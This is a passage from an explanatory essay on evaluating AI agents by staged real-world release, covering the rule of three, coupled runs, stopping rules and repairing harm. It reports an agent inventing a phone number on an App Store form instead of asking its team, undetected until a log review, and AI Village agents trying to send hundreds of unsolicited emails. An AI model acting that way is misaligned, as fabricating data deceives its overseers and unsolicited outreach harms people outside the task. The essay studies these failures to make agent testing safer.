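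When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking the team for it. The team had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app anyway, and nobody noticed the failure until a later review of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that a second agent watch such runs as they happen.

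A sandbox could have included a form with a phone number field, but only if its builder had thought of it. The real App Store supplied that detail, along with a ten-day wait and reviewers whom the team didn't control. One run is a good way to find such things but a poor way to measure how often they happen. One success in one attempt rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. One run of each of two agents also can't rank them, since the same agent may do better or worse on another day. A repeat a year later wouldn't be a fair comparison either, because the internet will have changed and may contain accounts of the first run.

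The run also tested little of the coupling. Apple's reviewers raised no real objections, so the agent never had to respond to a rejection. The agent submitted only one breathing app, so the run couldn't show whether thousands of automated submissions would change how Apple reviews apps. The team thought this likely enough to warn Apple four weeks before publishing. If Apple tightened its checks in response, later agents would succeed less often than this run suggests.

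### How much a clean record proves

Developers often move to the next stage because nothing has gone wrong in the current one. If each of *n* independent runs fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the shop could be 95% confident that the breach rate was below 0.1%.

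The rule applies only to independent runs, and coupled conversations aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations come from 30 towns, and in each town either everybody knows a trick that beats the agent or nobody does. The shop then has 30 independent observations, not 3,000, and can conclude only that the trick is probably known in fewer than about 10% of towns.

Coupling can also change *p* after the trial. The 0.1% bound is correct only until somebody discovers a trick and posts it on the forum. With the trick from the earlier example, breaches would then jump to at least 6% of conversations. More clean conversations before the discovery would have lowered the bound, but it still wouldn't have applied afterwards.

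### When to stop, and what not to test by release

The shop should write down its stopping rule before each stage begins, including the measure, the threshold, the person who can halt the release and the steps for undoing it. Waiting for the breach rate itself to pass the limit is usually too slow. In a region that the agent serves alone, the rate would be 2.4% in the first month, 2.9% in the second and 3.2% in the third, so a shop with a 3% limit would act only after three months. The clerks who took over would then find 35% of customers pressing them, up from 20% before the trial.

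It is better to watch the step in the loop that changes first. The share of customers who press would rise from 20% to 27% in the second month. With 10,000 conversations a month, that increase is far outside the margin of error, while the half-point rise in breaches is barely outside it. A rule to stop at 25% would end the trial a month earlier. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. The shop can require stronger evidence at each check for small losses, but for serious harm it should accept some false alarms and stop after a single case.

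Some harm from a trial can be shared out or repaired. About a month after its fee experiment, Airbnb ran a second one for a week with the higher and lower fees swapped, to make up for any losses to hosts. Harm to the French job seekers without an offer is harder to repair, because some of them may have missed out on a job due to the trial and nobody could easily tell which ones. In AI Village, a project that gives agents real goals and internet access, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails to people who had no part in the test. Consent from an agent's users doesn't cover people like these, and larger release stages affect more of them.

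Learning by release is the wrong method when a single failure would be intolerable, when nobody could reverse it, or when its effects would keep spreading after the agent stopped. It also often requires too many runs. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million clean, independent runs, and would expose people to the danger throughout. Developers can sometimes make a failure tolerable before release. The refund shop, for example, could cap the agent's total refunds at an amount it can afford to lose. No such cap can limit the harm from a mid-air collision, so an AI air traffic controller should stay in simulation and shadow trials until a human controller can check each instruction before a pilot receives it.
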